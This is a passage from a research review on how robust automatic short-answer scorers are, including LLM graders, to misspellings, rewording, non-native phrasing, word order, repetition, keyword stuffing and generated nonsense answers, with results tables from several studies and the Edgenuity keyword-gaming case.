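Horbach and colleagues tested the effect of worse spelling by adding artificial mistakes until up to half of the words were wrong. In one version, they added, deleted, replaced or swapped letters at random. In the other, they inserted misspellings that students had actually made, with the common ones appearing more often. Scorers that used only words got much worse as the mistakes increased, while those with character n-grams, many of which stay the same when a word is misspelled, held up well. Random mistakes did more damage than realistic ones, and mistakes in nouns, verbs and other content words did more damage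 than the same number spread over all words.

This suggests that character features compensate for misspellings, but Riordan, Flor and Pugh (2019), in *How to account for mispellings*, found less benefit in neural networks. Their basic network used a list of numbers to represent each word in its vocabulary. Misspellings usually weren't in that vocabulary, and the network represented all missing words with the same "unknown word" entry, so it couldn't distinguish "streched" from "vineager". The researchers added a component that processed the letters of each word, and separately tried correcting the spelling before scoring.

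They tested the four combinations on ASAP-SAS, on 118 questions from school classrooms, and on 20 questions from tests for adults, where the answers averaged 234 words. The table gives the mean QWK.

| Input to the network | ASAP-SAS | Classroom questions | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.756 | 0.776 | 0.508 |
| Words and characters | 0.760 | 0.780 | 0.512 |
| Words, spelling corrected | 0.766 | 0.782 | 0.659 |
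| Words and characters, spelling corrected | 0.771 | 0.783 | 0.661 |

Adding characters to the network's input improved scoring slightly on all three datasets. Riordan and colleagues found no significant sign on any of them that the improvement was larger for answers with more misspellings, which would be expected if characters helped the network handle misspellings. On ASAP-SAS, the word-only network's errors were about 15% larger for answers with two or more misspellings than for answers with none, after allowing for length and the human mark. Adding characters removed little of that difference.

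Spelling correction raised QWK more than using characters did, but its gain of 0.15 on long answers is hard to explain. Misspellings were less common in those answers than in ASAP-SAS (1.7% of words compared with 4.0%), and the paper's own regression estimates that correction reduced the errors on individual long answers by only about 0.6%. The paper doesn't reconcile that estimate with the QWK gain, so the gain is weak evidence about spelling in general.

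The two studies are compatible. Character n-grams clearly protect a simple scorer when a large share of words is misspelled, but students rarely misspell that many. At ordinary rates of misspelling, neither study found much effect on scores for character features to reduce.

### Paraphrases and language-model graders

Few studies have reworded factual short answers and had a language model mark them again. The closest is by Deng and colleagues, who gave Qwen 2.5-72B the question, the reference answer and the marking guidelines, then compared its marks with the human labels before and after each kind of change to the answers. Paraphrasing had a negligible or slightly positive effect on agreement. Synonym replacement reduced agreement the most, but typing mistakes, errors typical of text-scanning software, and irrelevant extra words also reduced it.

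The paraphrasing result is encouraging for students who use unfamiliar wording. The synonym result is harder to interpret, because the researchers didn't count how many replacements changed the meaning, as "alarm" did. They also measured agreement with human labels, not the share of marks that changed. Accuracy could stay the same even if paraphrasing made some wrong marks right and an equal number of right marks wrong.

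*The Veln(ia)s is in the Details* (Kostiuk, Vitman and colleagues, 2025) tested rewording in Latvian and Lithuanian. Language models wrote questions and reference answers from Wikipedia articles, then rewrote the answers by using synonyms, turning statements into exclamations, or adding background information. The test also included altered answers that did not match the reference, and the graders had to decide whether each answer matched. Two models with about 70 billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, were nearly perfect in both languages. Mistral Nemo, a smaller model, often failed to recognize synonyms in Lithuanian, even after seeing examples.

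Native speakers checked a sample of these rewrites, but they knew which ones were supposed to match, which may have made them more willing to agree. The task was also easier than marking schoolwork, since every matching answer started as a complete, well-written reference answer. Real students leave things out, and a grader then has to decide whether an unusual phrase expresses the missing idea.

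A rewrite can also change how educated or fluent the student sounds. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote good answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They made three altered versions of each answer: one with grammar and spelling mistakes, one in informal language and one with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. One informal solution to an equation included the line "just divide by 2 and boom x = 4". Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B scored every answer on a scale of 1 to 10, with explicit instructions to ignore grammar, spelling, style and informality.

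In programming and mathematics, the average penalties were small, and the only statistically significant one was Qwen's deduction of 0.4 points for non-native phrasing in mathematics. The penalties were much larger for essays, where Llama took off 1.9 points for informal language and 1.35 for non-native phrasing, and Qwen took off 1.2 and 0.9. The instruction to ignore style didn't prevent this. *Towards LLM-based Autograding for Short Textual Answers* (2023) had already noted that a language model marked down German exam answers for poor language.

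The essay penalties may not be entirely due to bias. Rewriting an argument in slang can make it less precise, and Jadhav and colleagues report no independent check that the rewritten essays were argued as well as the originals. The mathematics answers are closer to factual short answers, because the solution to an equation is either right or wrong.

In mathematics, the average is a poor guide to how individual scores changed. Llama's scores for mathematics answers fell by an average of 0.35 points when the language was informal, which was not statistically significant. The effect size in the paper implies a standard deviation of about 1.35 points, so the changes were very uneven. These figures would result if one answer lost six points, another lost one and the other 18 stayed the same, although other patterns would also fit. For informal essays, the standard deviation was only about 0.45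 points, which means that nearly all of them lost about two points.

The original answers were all good (the researchers gave them marks of 7 to 10), and both models gave most of the mathematics answers nearly full marks. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about partly right answers, which are the hardest for automatic scorers to mark even in ordinary wording.

### A scorer for personal skills

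*Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) is the most detailed re-scoring study of a recent language-model system. It concerns a test of personal and professional skills, such as teamwork and ethical responsibility, rather than subject knowledge. In one question, two friends leading a group project disagree about a strict schedule, and students explain how the friends could have worked together better. A good answer suggests ways to manage differences and resolve the conflict. Walsh and Ivan both work for Acuity Insights, the company that runs the test.

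The scorer first uses GPT-5-series models to detect features of a good answer, such as collaborative behaviour, then uses a regression model to combine these features into a score from 1 to 5. The company trained it on 26,571 answers marked by people. For the experiments, Walsh and Ivan chose 545 answers by 318 students, covering all 30 questions and the whole range of scores. They altered every answer in several ways and scored each version.

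They report the average shift as Cohen's *d*, which is the shift divided by a standard deviation. Their figures are consistent with using the standard deviation of the scores, about 1.2 points, so a *d* of −0.24 is a loss of roughly 0.3 points. Jadhav and colleagues used the standard deviation of the changes in score, so the two studies' values of *d* are not comparable.

| Change | Mean score | *d* |
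|---|---|---|
| None | 3.11 | |
| Random edits to 10% of characters | 3.21 | 0.09 |
| Random edits to 30% of characters | 2.98 | −0.11 |
| Random edits to 40% of characters | 2.24 | −0.70 |
| Random edits to 50% of characters | 1.70 | −1.28 |
| Rewritten at a US grade 3 reading level | 2.89 | −0.19 |
| Rewritten at a US grade 13 reading level | 3.22 | 0.10 |
| Whole answer repeated | 2.82 | −0.24 |
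| Sentence added naming the skill tested | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| Scenario restated | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| Stock phrase added | 3.28 | 0.16 |
| Paired with another question on the same skill | 2.38 | −0.62 |
| Paired with a question on a different skill | 1.69 | −1.33 |

The scorer tolerated misspellings very well. The edits replaced, deleted or inserted letters at random. At a rate of 30%, about 88% of six-letter words contain at least one edit. In the paper's example, "our scoring system" becomes "ofur ecsrind sytv". Few students spell that badly, yet the average score fell by only 0.13 points. At 40%, many answers were close to random strings and deserved a lower score.

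Walsh and Ivan had GPT-5 mini change the reading level of the answers by rewriting them with simpler or more complex words and sentences. They measured reading level with the Flesch–Kincaid formula, which uses word and sentence length to estimate how many years of schooling a reader needs. The originals averaged 10.5 years. One answer about the group project had a reading level of 4.6, and so did a version for young children that replaced "outlining a rough timeline" with making "a simple plan with dates".

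The paper describes the effect of reading level as very small or negligible for differences of up to about six grades. Over the full ten grades tested, the average score rose with reading level from 2.89 to 3.22, increasing at nearly every step. That third of a point is about as much as an answer lost when it was repeated in full. The simplest versions may have scored lower because they left out some of the content, not because their language was less sophisticated. They averaged 42 words, compared with 54 in the originals. The paper gives an example of a faithful rewrite but no systematic check of the others.

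The added text mostly did not raise scores. Restating the scenario made the answers 77% longer but did not change the average score, and repeating the whole answer lowered it. By contrast, an earlier study cited in the paper found that repetition raised the average score from a transformer-based essay scorer by 0.93 on a scale of 1 to 6. The stock phrase, a promise to be respectful and avoid confrontation and judgment, raised scores by 0.17 points. It adds a little relevant content, so a small gain may be legitimate, but a student can memorize it without having the skill. The spread of scores also narrowed from 1.17 to 1.02, which is consistent with weak answers gaining the most. Walsh and Ivan tested only one such phrase and recommend testing more, including combinations.

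The last two rows of the table show the results of a check that the scorer isn't simply insensitive, in which the researchers paired each unchanged answer with the wrong question. When the new question tested a different skill, the average score fell to 1.69, and 35% of answers got the minimum score, compared with 3.7% originally. When it tested the same skill, answers kept about two-thirds of their points above the minimum, even though they discussed a different situation. The scorer looks for similar features in answers to all questions about one skill, so a general answer about collaboration can earn credit without addressing the problem in the question. In a test of subject knowledge, an answer to the wrong question would normally deserve no credit.

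The study doesn't report how many individual scores changed, or how much scores varied when the same text was scored twice. Editing 10% of the characters raised the average score by 0.1. That increase is hard to attribute to bad spelling, so it gives some idea of how much random variation to expect. The evidence suggests that this scorer's averages are stable under most changes of form, but it can't show that a particular student would have got the same score with different words.

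### Weak writers in real classrooms

Artificial rewrites may also miss how real students' writing differs. Two studies of real answers compared automatic scores with human ones to see whether students who write less well were at a disadvantage.

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, trained BERT scorers on 21 questions from California's Grade 8 science test. On the questions with the most data, each answered by about 30,000 English learners, human markers scored those learners a median of 0.54 points below other students on a scale of 0 to 2. A scorer trained on a natural mixture of both groups produced the same gap. With only about 200 learners per question, the composition of the training data mattered more. The human gap was 0.49 points, but it fell to 0.37 with a scorer trained on equal numbers from both groups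 and to 0.14 with one trained only on English learners' answers.

The scorers with smaller gaps weren't necessarily fairer. The one trained only on learners' answers had a median accuracy of 54%, compared with 76% for the one trained on the natural mixture. Matching gaps are also weak evidence of equal treatment, because a scorer can reproduce the average difference between two groups while making more errors, both too high and too low, for one of them. Guo and colleagues report accuracy for all students together, so their figures can't rule this out.

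*AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations* (Feser and Tschisgale, 2026) looked at errors on individual answers. Grade 9 students in Hamburg wrote the 116 explanations it used, of why an astronaut in space can hear a colleague only when their helmets touch. An expert rated the physics from 0 to 2 and, separately, the vocabulary and sentence structure from 0 to 4, ignoring spelling and punctuation. The researchers compared the expert's physics ratings with scores from eleven automatic scorers: nine classifiers trained on sentence embeddings, plus GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini with the expert's scoring rules in their prompts.

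All eleven scorers were more likely to underrate the physics when the language was weaker, although for some the link was not statistically significant. Each one-point drop in the language rating multiplied the odds of underrating by between 1.3 and 3.9. A scorer that underrated 10% of answers at one language level would therefore underrate about 13% to 30% at the next level down. Better language didn't consistently lead to overrating.

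This result is more worrying than those from most of the rewording experiments, and it concerns real answers to a factual question. However, it comes from only one question, and vocabulary is hard to separate from physics. The language rating rewarded precise scientific terms, and even a fair marker may find an answer without them harder to interpret. Researchers could separate vocabulary from physics by rewriting the weaker explanations in better German, having experts confirm that the physics was unchanged, and scoring them again.

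## Do scorers grade meaning or matching words?

Rewording tests change an answer's words but keep its meaning. Scorers can also be tested the other way, by changing the meaning while keeping most of the words, and then the mark should change. A scorer small enough to work out by hand shows why this is hard to get right.

### A toy scorer

The question is what pandas eat. The scorer reduces each word to its base form, so "pandas" becomes "panda" and "eats" becomes "eat". It then gives 1 point each for "panda", "eat" and "bamboo", wherever they occur, and an answer needs 3 points to pass.

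A second version also scores word order. It adds 2 points if "eat" comes directly before "bamboo", and an answer needs 4 points to pass.

| Answer | Right? | Words only (3 to pass) | Words and pair (4 to pass) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas eat bamboo | Yes | 3, pass | 5, pass |
| Bamboo eat pandas | No | 3, pass | 3, fail |
| Pandas do not eat bamboo | No | 3, pass | 5, pass |
| They live on a woody grass | Yes | 0, fail | 0, fail |
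| Bamboo is what pandas eat | Yes | 3, pass | 3, fail |

Bamboo is a woody grass, so the fourth answer is true, although a strict marker might require the name. The word-only scorer rejects it and accepts two wrong answers. With the word pair added, the scorer rejects the shuffled answer, but it also rejects "Bamboo is what pandas eat", which the word-only scorer accepted. The negated answer still passes because "eat" and "bamboo" are next to each other.

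If the scorer took off 2 points for "not", the wrong answer "Pandas do not eat bamboo" would drop to 3 points and fail, but so would the correct answer "Pandas do not eat meat, they eat bamboo".

An instance-based scorer will learn that a word pair matters only if its marked answers include enough cases where the pair makes a difference.

### What sentence structure adds

Higgins and colleagues measured how much structure helps in scoring the ASAP short answers. They started with a scorer that used mainly words and character strings, along with topics, grammatical errors and answer length, then added several kinds of features that depend on how the words fit together.

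The most useful kind of feature came from a parser, a program that works out the grammatical relations in a sentence. A parser identifies "bamboo" as the object of "eat" in "Pandas often eat fresh bamboo", even though the words aren't adjacent, and as the subject in "Bamboo eats pandas". For each question, the scorer used the 1,000 most common relations in the answers as features.

With all the new features, average QWK rose from 0.759 to 0.768. Adding only the parser's relations raised it to 0.767, while adding runs of up to three words lowered it to 0.756. A scorer that used only words and character strings reached 0.753. Higgins and colleagues argue that the 0.009 gain isn't negligible, because only 0.011 separated first place from tenth on the competition's public leaderboard. But that mostly shows how close the competitors were. Misspellings and broken grammar make students' answers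 hard to parse, so a better parser might have added more.

Their stronger argument is about validity, or whether a test measures the knowledge it is supposed to measure. The rubrics are meant to reward more than word choice, so a scorer that responds only to vocabulary measures the wrong thing, even if its marks usually match a human's. It also gives students a reason to memorize vocabulary instead of learning the subject, which test designers call negative washback.

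This argument is sound but limited, because including structural features doesn't guarantee that they will carry enough weight to fail a bad answer. They do in the toy scorer, where single words alone can't earn 4 points. A trained scorer gets its weights from ordinary answers, in which the right words usually come in a sensible order, so training is unlikely to give structure much weight. Higgins and colleagues didn't test their scorer on answers with the right vocabulary and the wrong structure, so the small gain shows only that structure seldom decides the mark of an ordinary answer, not that it is unimportant.

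### The case for counting words

Perhaps structure seldom matters because students who use the right words usually have the right idea. The best evidence for this is in *How Well Can Passage Meaning be Derived without Using Word Order?* (Landauer, Laham and colleagues, 1997), which compared human markers with a program that ignored word order.

The program used latent semantic analysis (LSA), an early way of representing meaning with numbers. LSA counts how often each word occurs in each passage of a text collection, then compresses the table of counts so that every word has a list of a few hundred numbers. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists. The list for a passage is the average of the lists for its words. LSA could therefore give "woody grass" and "bamboo" similar lists, but it gives "Pandas eat bamboo" the same list as those three words in any other order.

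In the main experiment, 94 undergraduates wrote about 250 words each on the anatomy and function of the heart. Two professional readers from ETS marked how much each student knew, on a scale of 1 to 5. To mark an essay, the program averaged the readers' marks for the ten essays most similar to it and combined that average with a measure of how much relevant vocabulary the essay contained.

The two readers' marks correlated at 0.77 (1 would be perfect), and the program's marks correlated equally well with the readers' average. The program's marks also predicted the students' results on a separate short-answer test on the heart somewhat better than the readers' marks did, with a correlation of 0.81 compared with 0.70. Essay length didn't explain this, since the number of words barely correlated with either the readers' marks or the test results.

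Landauer and colleagues suggest that a long, correct explanation limits the choice of words so much that the same words could hardly express a very different meaning. They acknowledge exceptions, and construct two sentences that LSA represents identically. In one, an office worker with a drinking problem has "hit the bottle", and in the other, an office manager hits a sales worker with a bottle.

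Landauer (2003), in *Pasteur's Quadrant, Computational Linguistics, LSA, Education*, concedes that the argument is weaker for short answers. LSA fell well short of human reliability on them because of grammar, especially negation, and because short answers often require one specific term, for which a related word won't do. Landauer argues that the effects of grammar on individual sentences tend to average out in a long passage, which can't happen in a one-sentence answer.

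Landauer also estimated how much of a sentence's information comes from word choice rather than word order. Someone who knows 100,000 words can choose the words of a 20-word sentence in $100{,}000^{20}$ ways, which is 332 bits of information. The words can go in $20!$ orders, which adds 61 bits, so word choice accounts for 332/393, or 84%. In Landauer's experience, ignoring word order was less safe for short answers, although the same arithmetic suggests it should be safer, since word choice accounts for 95% of the information in a three-word answer. Counting bits gives every difference between sentences equal importance, but the mark for a short answer may depend on one "not".

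So the right words are good evidence of the right idea in a long explanation, but weaker evidence in a short answer. The students in these experiments also had no reason to tailor their wording to a program that ignored word order.

### Taking answers apart

Unlike LSA, a transformer can in principle tell an answer from a copy with its words shuffled. *A Transformer for SAG* (Willms and Padó, 2022) tested whether a trained scorer actually does so.

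Willms and Padó started with a version of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, that was already trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They fine-tuned one copy on Beetle and another on SciEntsBank. Each copy compared a student's answer with the reference answer and marked it right or wrong, about as accurately as the best published systems. The researchers then altered the test answers and ran the scorers again. For example, they shuffled "there is a damaged bulb" into "bulb there damaged is a", or removed the nouns to leave "there is a damaged".

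The table restates their results as the percentage of answers the scorers accepted. The answers were new, but the questions were in the training data. "Right" and "wrong" refer to the answers before the changes.

| Change to the answer | Beetle: right | Beetle: wrong | SciEntsBank: right | SciEntsBank: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.6 | 9.5 | 75.1 | 12.4 |
| Shuffled | 58.5 | 4.0 | 70.4 | 15.3 |
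| Only content words kept | 56.8 | 4.2 | 64.4 | 12.1 |
| Only content words kept, then shuffled | 38.0 | 2.7 | 62.5 | 10.1 |
| Nouns removed | 58.0 | 7.3 | 52.4 | 9.8 |
| Verbs removed | 75.6 | 8.0 | 63.5 | 13.4 |
| Adjectives removed | 65.9 | 7.3 | 55.4 | 9.8 |
| Adverbs removed | 73.8 | 7.8 | 73.8 | 14.0 |
| Repeated once | 90.9 | 26.2 | 83.0 | 27.4 |
| Repeated twice | 94.9 | 37.6 | 88.9 | 39.4 |

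Content words here are nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs.

The Beetle scorer clearly uses word order, since when the words were shuffled it rejected about a third of the right answers it had accepted before. The SciEntsBank scorer hardly uses word order, and on new SciEntsBank questions it accepted 87% of right answers with or without shuffling. Both scorers started from the same network, so the difference must come from the questions and answers. Willms and Padó suggest that the subject matter explains it. Many Beetle questions are about electrical circuits, where it matters which component connects to which, and students express this through word order.

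Removing the nouns caused many correct answers to fail in both datasets, as it should if the scorers respond to content. But more than half of the correct answers still passed without any nouns. RoBERTa was originally trained to fill in missing words, and Willms and Padó think this may help it handle the gaps.

Deleting words also shortens an answer, and the shorter length alone could have lowered its mark. To check this, Willms and Padó replaced the deleted words with dashes, and the results were mostly similar. They also tried fillers such as "thing" and "do", which generally made performance worse.

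Willms and Padó didn't have people mark the altered answers, so the experiment shows what the scorers respond to but not how often they were wrong. A teacher might well accept "is damaged bulb" but would probably hesitate over "there is a damaged". Repeated answers are easier to judge, because saying the same thing two or three times doesn't change what it means.

### Longer answers

Both scorers were much more likely to accept a wrong answer when it was repeated. With three copies of the answer, the false acceptance rate rose from 9.5% to 37.6% for Beetle and from 12.4% to 39.4% for SciEntsBank.

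Willms and Padó also generated meaningless answers by drawing words at random from the test answers, with 200 answers in each of three length ranges. The scorers accepted 2.5% (Beetle) and 4.5% (SciEntsBank) of the shortest answers, but 57% and 67% of the longest. One of the long answers has 93 words and starts "a and c path state difference bulb".

The scorers probably learned this from the training data, where right answers tend to be somewhat longer than wrong ones. The median right answer in Beetle has 54 characters and the median wrong one has 41. In SciEntsBank, the medians are 60 and 51. The training data had no examples of long answers that were worthless.

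Length affects other scorers in different ways. Word overlap lowers the scores of long answers, as in the voltage example. An n-gram scorer may raise them, since a longer text contains more of the n-grams that earn credit. Three of the five prize-winning ASAP entries also used length directly as a feature. In c-rater, each added sentence is another chance to match a model sentence.

The evidence on language-model graders is mixed and comes mostly from writing other than short answers. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found that, for the ASAP 2.0 essays, word count had a correlation of 0.71 with human marks but only 0.39 with a language model's. On a second set of essays, the model's marks followed length somewhat more closely than the human ones did. *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (2025) found that GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0, unlike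 human judges, seldom gave low scores to long answers. The answers in that study weren't written by students for a test, and the models' average scores changed relatively little with length.

Correlations like these can't show whether a scorer rewards length itself or the extra content that longer texts often contain. Repeating an answer tests this because it adds length without adding content. When Walsh and Ivan repeated answers in a test of their GPT-5-based scorer of personal skills, marks went down.

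### Overlap with the reference answer

A scorer that counts shared words can't detect whether the student has combined them correctly. Embeddings match more paraphrases but can have the same weakness, since two sentences about the same things may have similar embeddings even if they contradict each other. Language-model graders are also given the reference answer, so they too could be giving marks mainly for shared vocabulary.

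Zhao and Li compared the marks that GPT, DeepSeek and Qianwen gave to the 996 SciEntsBank answers, averaged over three runs, with simple measures of length and word overlap. They used the dataset's official right-or-wrong labels as the standard.

Their main statistic is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

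| Scoring method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.585 |
| Overlap with the reference answer, giving rarer words more weight | 0.710 |
| Plain word overlap with the reference answer | 0.741 |
| Formula combining length and overlap | 0.756 |
| Qianwen | 0.872 |
| DeepSeek | 0.900 |
| GPT | 0.909 |

Word overlap alone ranks the right answer first about three times out of four, so using the right words is some evidence of having the right idea. The language models do considerably better, which means their marks contain information these overlap measures miss.

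Of the five ratings behind each score, the rating for relating the concepts correctly had the highest correlation with the official labels for all three models. For GPT, the correlation was 0.65, compared with 0.61 for covering the concepts. The difference is also small for DeepSeek, but larger for Qianwen (0.59 compared with 0.49).

The comparison includes only simple overlap measures, with no embeddings or fine-tuned transformer, so beating them is a low bar. Zhao and Li also didn't try a plain instruction to mark each answer right or wrong, so the study can't show whether rating five qualities helped. And a grader can beat word overlap on average while still being misled by it on wrong answers that share many words with the reference and right answers that share few. The study doesn't report results for these answers separately.

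The error counts imply that 250 of the 996 answers were officially right and 746 wrong. With a pass mark of 3 out of 4, GPT rejected 77 of the right answers (31%) and accepted 77 of the wrong ones (10%). Qianwen was stricter, rejecting half of the right answers and accepting 6% of the wrong ones. Lowering Qianwen's pass mark to 2.5 reduced false rejections to 21% but raised false acceptances to 20%.

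All three models misgraded the same 89 answers. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared only about 12. Some of the 89 may have doubtful official labels, but the models seem to share weaknesses. If so, a majority vote among them would repeat the errors.

Another way to test for matching is to remove the reference answer. *Performance of the Pre-Trained Large Language Model GPT-4* (2023) did this on SciEntsBank, and GPT-4's performance fell only from 0.744 to 0.731 on a measure with a maximum of 1. On Beetle, GPT-4 did better without the reference answer. It evidently didn't need to match words with the reference answer to perform this well, though it might still have given credit for words from the question or for terms it associated with the topic.

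Deng and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5-72B, choosing among the five SciEntsBank labels, often marked answers "partially correct" when the official label was "irrelevant". This would fit a model that gives credit for being on topic, but they didn't test whether the vocabulary of those answers was the cause.

Hardy argues more broadly that training to predict text rewards fluent wording and familiar patterns, which would explain language models' lower agreement on reading questions. But Higgins and colleagues saw a similar gap in 2014 with a scorer that had no such training. It did best on two biology questions that ask for a list of concepts or processes, and fell further behind human markers on two reading questions that ask for a conclusion supported by examples. Training to predict text therefore can't be the whole explanation. Questions that ask for a supported conclusion are probably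 harder for any scorer, because the right words are less predictable and how the student connects them matters more.

### Negation and contradiction

Adding "not" can reverse an answer's meaning but hardly lowers its word overlap, as the voltage example showed. Some programs even discard "not" before scoring, along with other very common words.

An n-gram scorer does use the word "not", but may not learn much from it, since it occurs in both right and wrong answers. Looking for negative words isn't enough either. "Pandas eat nothing but bamboo" is right even though it contains a negative word, and "Pandas refuse to eat bamboo" is wrong without one. Students can also contradict the right answer by swapping two things. If the right answer is that cloth will become more expensive and plastics cheaper, a student who reverses them can use exactly the same words.

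Transformers have the information they need to recognize these differences, but it is less clear how well they use it. Willms and Padó cite earlier research in which BERT was insensitive to negation when predicting a missing word. Their own experiment doesn't settle whether scorers are also insensitive to it. They deleted "not" along with all other adverbs. Deleting "not" from a right answer often makes it wrong, so a scorer that then rejects the answer may be correct.

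The dataset labels give some evidence about language-model graders. SciEntsBank and Beetle both have a "contradictory" label for answers that conflict with the reference. In the 2023 test, GPT-4 missed many of Beetle's contradictory answers when it had to choose among three labels, but it usually labelled them "incorrect", which would also earn the student no marks. The distinction matters more for feedback, since a student who believes the opposite of the right answer needs different help from one who has left something out.

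Zhao and Li's averages are also fairly reassuring. On their scale of 0 to 4, right answers averaged about 3, while contradictory answers averaged 1.48 with GPT, 1.22 with Qianwen and 1.10 with DeepSeek. GPT scored contradictory and irrelevant answers almost the same, whereas DeepSeek scored contradictory answers half a point lower than irrelevant ones.

The rating for avoiding contradictions had one of the weakest correlations with the official labels, only 0.29 for DeepSeek. That isn't necessarily a fault, because an incomplete or irrelevant answer can be wrong without contradicting anything. The share of contradictory answers that reached the pass mark of 3 would be more important, but Zhao and Li don't report it. Quite a few could have passed even with an average of 1.48.

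## Can word lists, copied phrases and nonsense earn marks?

Students who don't know an answer can repeat what they have written, copy words from the question, or list terms that seem relevant. They don't need technical skill to do this; they only need to suspect that a program is marking their answers. These tricks sometimes work because many scoring programs give little weight to how words fit together.

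### Keyword lists on Edgenuity

The best-known case dates from the start of the 2020 school year, when the pandemic had moved many American lessons online. The 12-year-old son of Dana Simmons, a historian at the University of California, scored 50 out of 100 on his first short-answer history homework. According to The Independent's *Students uncover method to manipulate AI grading algorithm*, Edgenuity, an online learning platform, returned the mark within seconds. Simmons looked at the correct answers Edgenuity then showed and guessed that the software was searching for keywords. Her son began writing two sentences followed by a list of every word that might be relevant, and Simmons reported that he then got 100% on every assignment.

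One of his answers appears in Curmudgucation's *A Seventh Grader Kicks Edgenuity's Dumb Robograding Butt* (2020), a blog post based on a public radio report. The question asked how Constantinople's location helped it grow wealthy. He wrote two sentences saying that the city was between two seas and between Europe and Asia Minor, on many trade routes, and then added the list "Profit Diversity Spain Gaul China India Africa". The sentences answer the question fairly well, so a teacher might have given them full marks without the list.

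Other students' accounts are stronger evidence that someone could get credit without knowing the answer. Techdirt's *Students, Parents Figure Out School Is Using AI To Grade Exams* (2020) quotes interviews from the technology site The Verge. Two students at other schools said they often pasted the question into the answer box, and one said this had earned full credit "pretty much every time" for a whole semester. Another said they submitted batches of related words only when "completely clueless", and that this worked more often than not.

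These accounts come from a handful of people, and none of the reports describes a controlled test. But Edgenuity's website confirmed that, on some questions, an answer with none of the keywords got 0% and an answer with at least one got 100%. On others, the percentage depended on how many keywords the answer contained, which would fit the boy's original mark of 50. Under either rule, adding more guesses can raise the mark but never lower it. The rules also cause false rejections, because a correct answer that uses none of the keywords gets 0%.

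Edgenuity replied that its scores were only guidance for teachers, who could change them, but some students doubted that their teachers checked. More than 20,000 schools used the platform, but Privacy International's *Students and parents learn to game Edgenuity algorithmic grading system* notes that short-answer questions were only a small part of the work, so the number of schools is a poor guide to how many grades were wrong.

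### Measuring how much a trick helps

Edgenuity's rules were unusually crude. Higgins and Heilman (2014), in *Managing What We Can Measure*, tested much better scorers, the open-source programs from the ASAP short-answer competition. They wanted test makers to measure the risk of gaming before using a scorer.

*Systems and methods for evaluating susceptibility of automated scoring engines* (Higgins, Bejar and colleagues, 2019), an ETS patent first filed in 2013, describes the method and gives results for three scorers on ten questions. This is almost certainly the same experiment, although the patent doesn't name ASAP. ASAP also had ten questions, Heilman is one of the inventors, and one of the scorers is called LT, the initials of the competition's winner, Luis Tandalla.

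As in the rewording tests, the researchers changed real answers and scored them again. They measured the average gain, which the patent calls score lift:

$$\text{score lift} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\text{Score}\big(s(R_i)\big) - \text{Score}(R_i)\Big]$$

Here $R_i$ is one of the $N$ original answers and $s(R_i)$ is the same answer after the change. The researchers tried three kinds of change, alone and together:

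- repeating the whole answer once or twice more
- adding 15 or 30 random words from the question
- adding between 5 and 30 words from a list of academic vocabulary

That makes 53 possible strategies. For each scorer and question, the researchers reported the one with the highest lift. The scorer JZ was the most vulnerable. On each of questions 4, 8, 9 and 10, the best strategy against it raised the average score by more than a point. If these are the ASAP questions, all four are scored from 0 to 2, so the gain was more than half of the scale.

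Tricks used alone had less effect. Adding two extra copies of the answer raised JZ's scores by an average of 0.18 points, and the other two scorers were less susceptible. Adding random words from the question raised scores from all three.

The largest gains overstate what a student could expect, because the researchers picked the best of 53 strategies after seeing the results. A student would have to guess which strategy works best, although students who get instant marks can experiment, as the Simmons family did. Score lift also averages over good and bad answers, so it can't show how many wrong answers ended up with a passing score. Every altered answer still contains the student's original one, so the experiment can't show how a strategy would score if the response contained no worthwhile answer.

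### 25,000 worthless answers

In *Don't take “nswvtnvakgxpm” for an answer*, Ding, Riordan and colleagues (2020) generated 25,000 answers that should earn no marks, 1,000 by each of 25 methods. The examples below are for an ASAP question that asks how pandas are similar to koalas and how both differ from pythons.

| Method | Example |
|---|---|
| Random characters | "fcwowtpmqalwkjxldrldvc bw fhgkter" |
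| Random English words | "footage flubbed birthplace parry's cicadas" |
| Runs of 1 to 5 characters | "nothke fthon thechaney adas eatats" |
| Runs of 1 to 5 words | "swallow one they are australia because almost only" |
| Nouns on the topic | "panda eat bamboo koala eucalyptus python America" |
| Right answers with the words shuffled | "bamboo eucalyptus resources eats koalas need eat" |
| Text from GPT-2, an early language model | "which is the same as eating a human" |

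The runs of characters and words account for 20 of the 25 methods. Ding and colleagues made a separate set for each length from one to five, taking the runs from either general English or real student answers, with common runs appearing more often. They identified the nouns with a program that labels parts of speech, which explains why "eat" is among them.

Ding and colleagues included random letters as a minimum standard, since no sound scorer should give them credit, though few students would type them in an exam. The noun lists and the GPT-2 text are closer to real cheating. The GPT-2 text, which continues the opening words of student answers, was meant to imitate a student who copies loosely related sentences from the internet.

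Two scorers, trained on ordinary ASAP answers, marked the results. One was an n-gram scorer that used 10,000 character sequences, 10,000 word sequences and the answer's length. The other, the neural network that Riordan, Flor and Pugh had used to study misspellings, processed both words and characters.

Ding and colleagues measured the adversarial rejection rate, the share of deliberately worthless answers that a scorer gives zero. Any answer scoring above zero counts as accepted, so on a question marked from 0 to 3, one point counts the same as full marks, and a student whose answer was accepted would not necessarily have passed.

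The n-gram scorer rejected about 77% of the worthless answers on average and the neural network only 53%, although the neural network scored real answers better, with a QWK of 0.77 compared with 0.67. The n-gram scorer rejected more of every type of worthless answer, so its advantage doesn't depend on the mix of methods used to generate them. But the averages are a poor guide to how often a cheating student would succeed, because they depend on that mix, and most of the methods string together short runs.

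Both scorers accepted answers made from student vocabulary more often than answers made from general English. For the n-gram scorer, shuffled correct answers were the hardest type to reject, presumably because they keep all the original words. Up to 60% of the shuffled answers got some credit.

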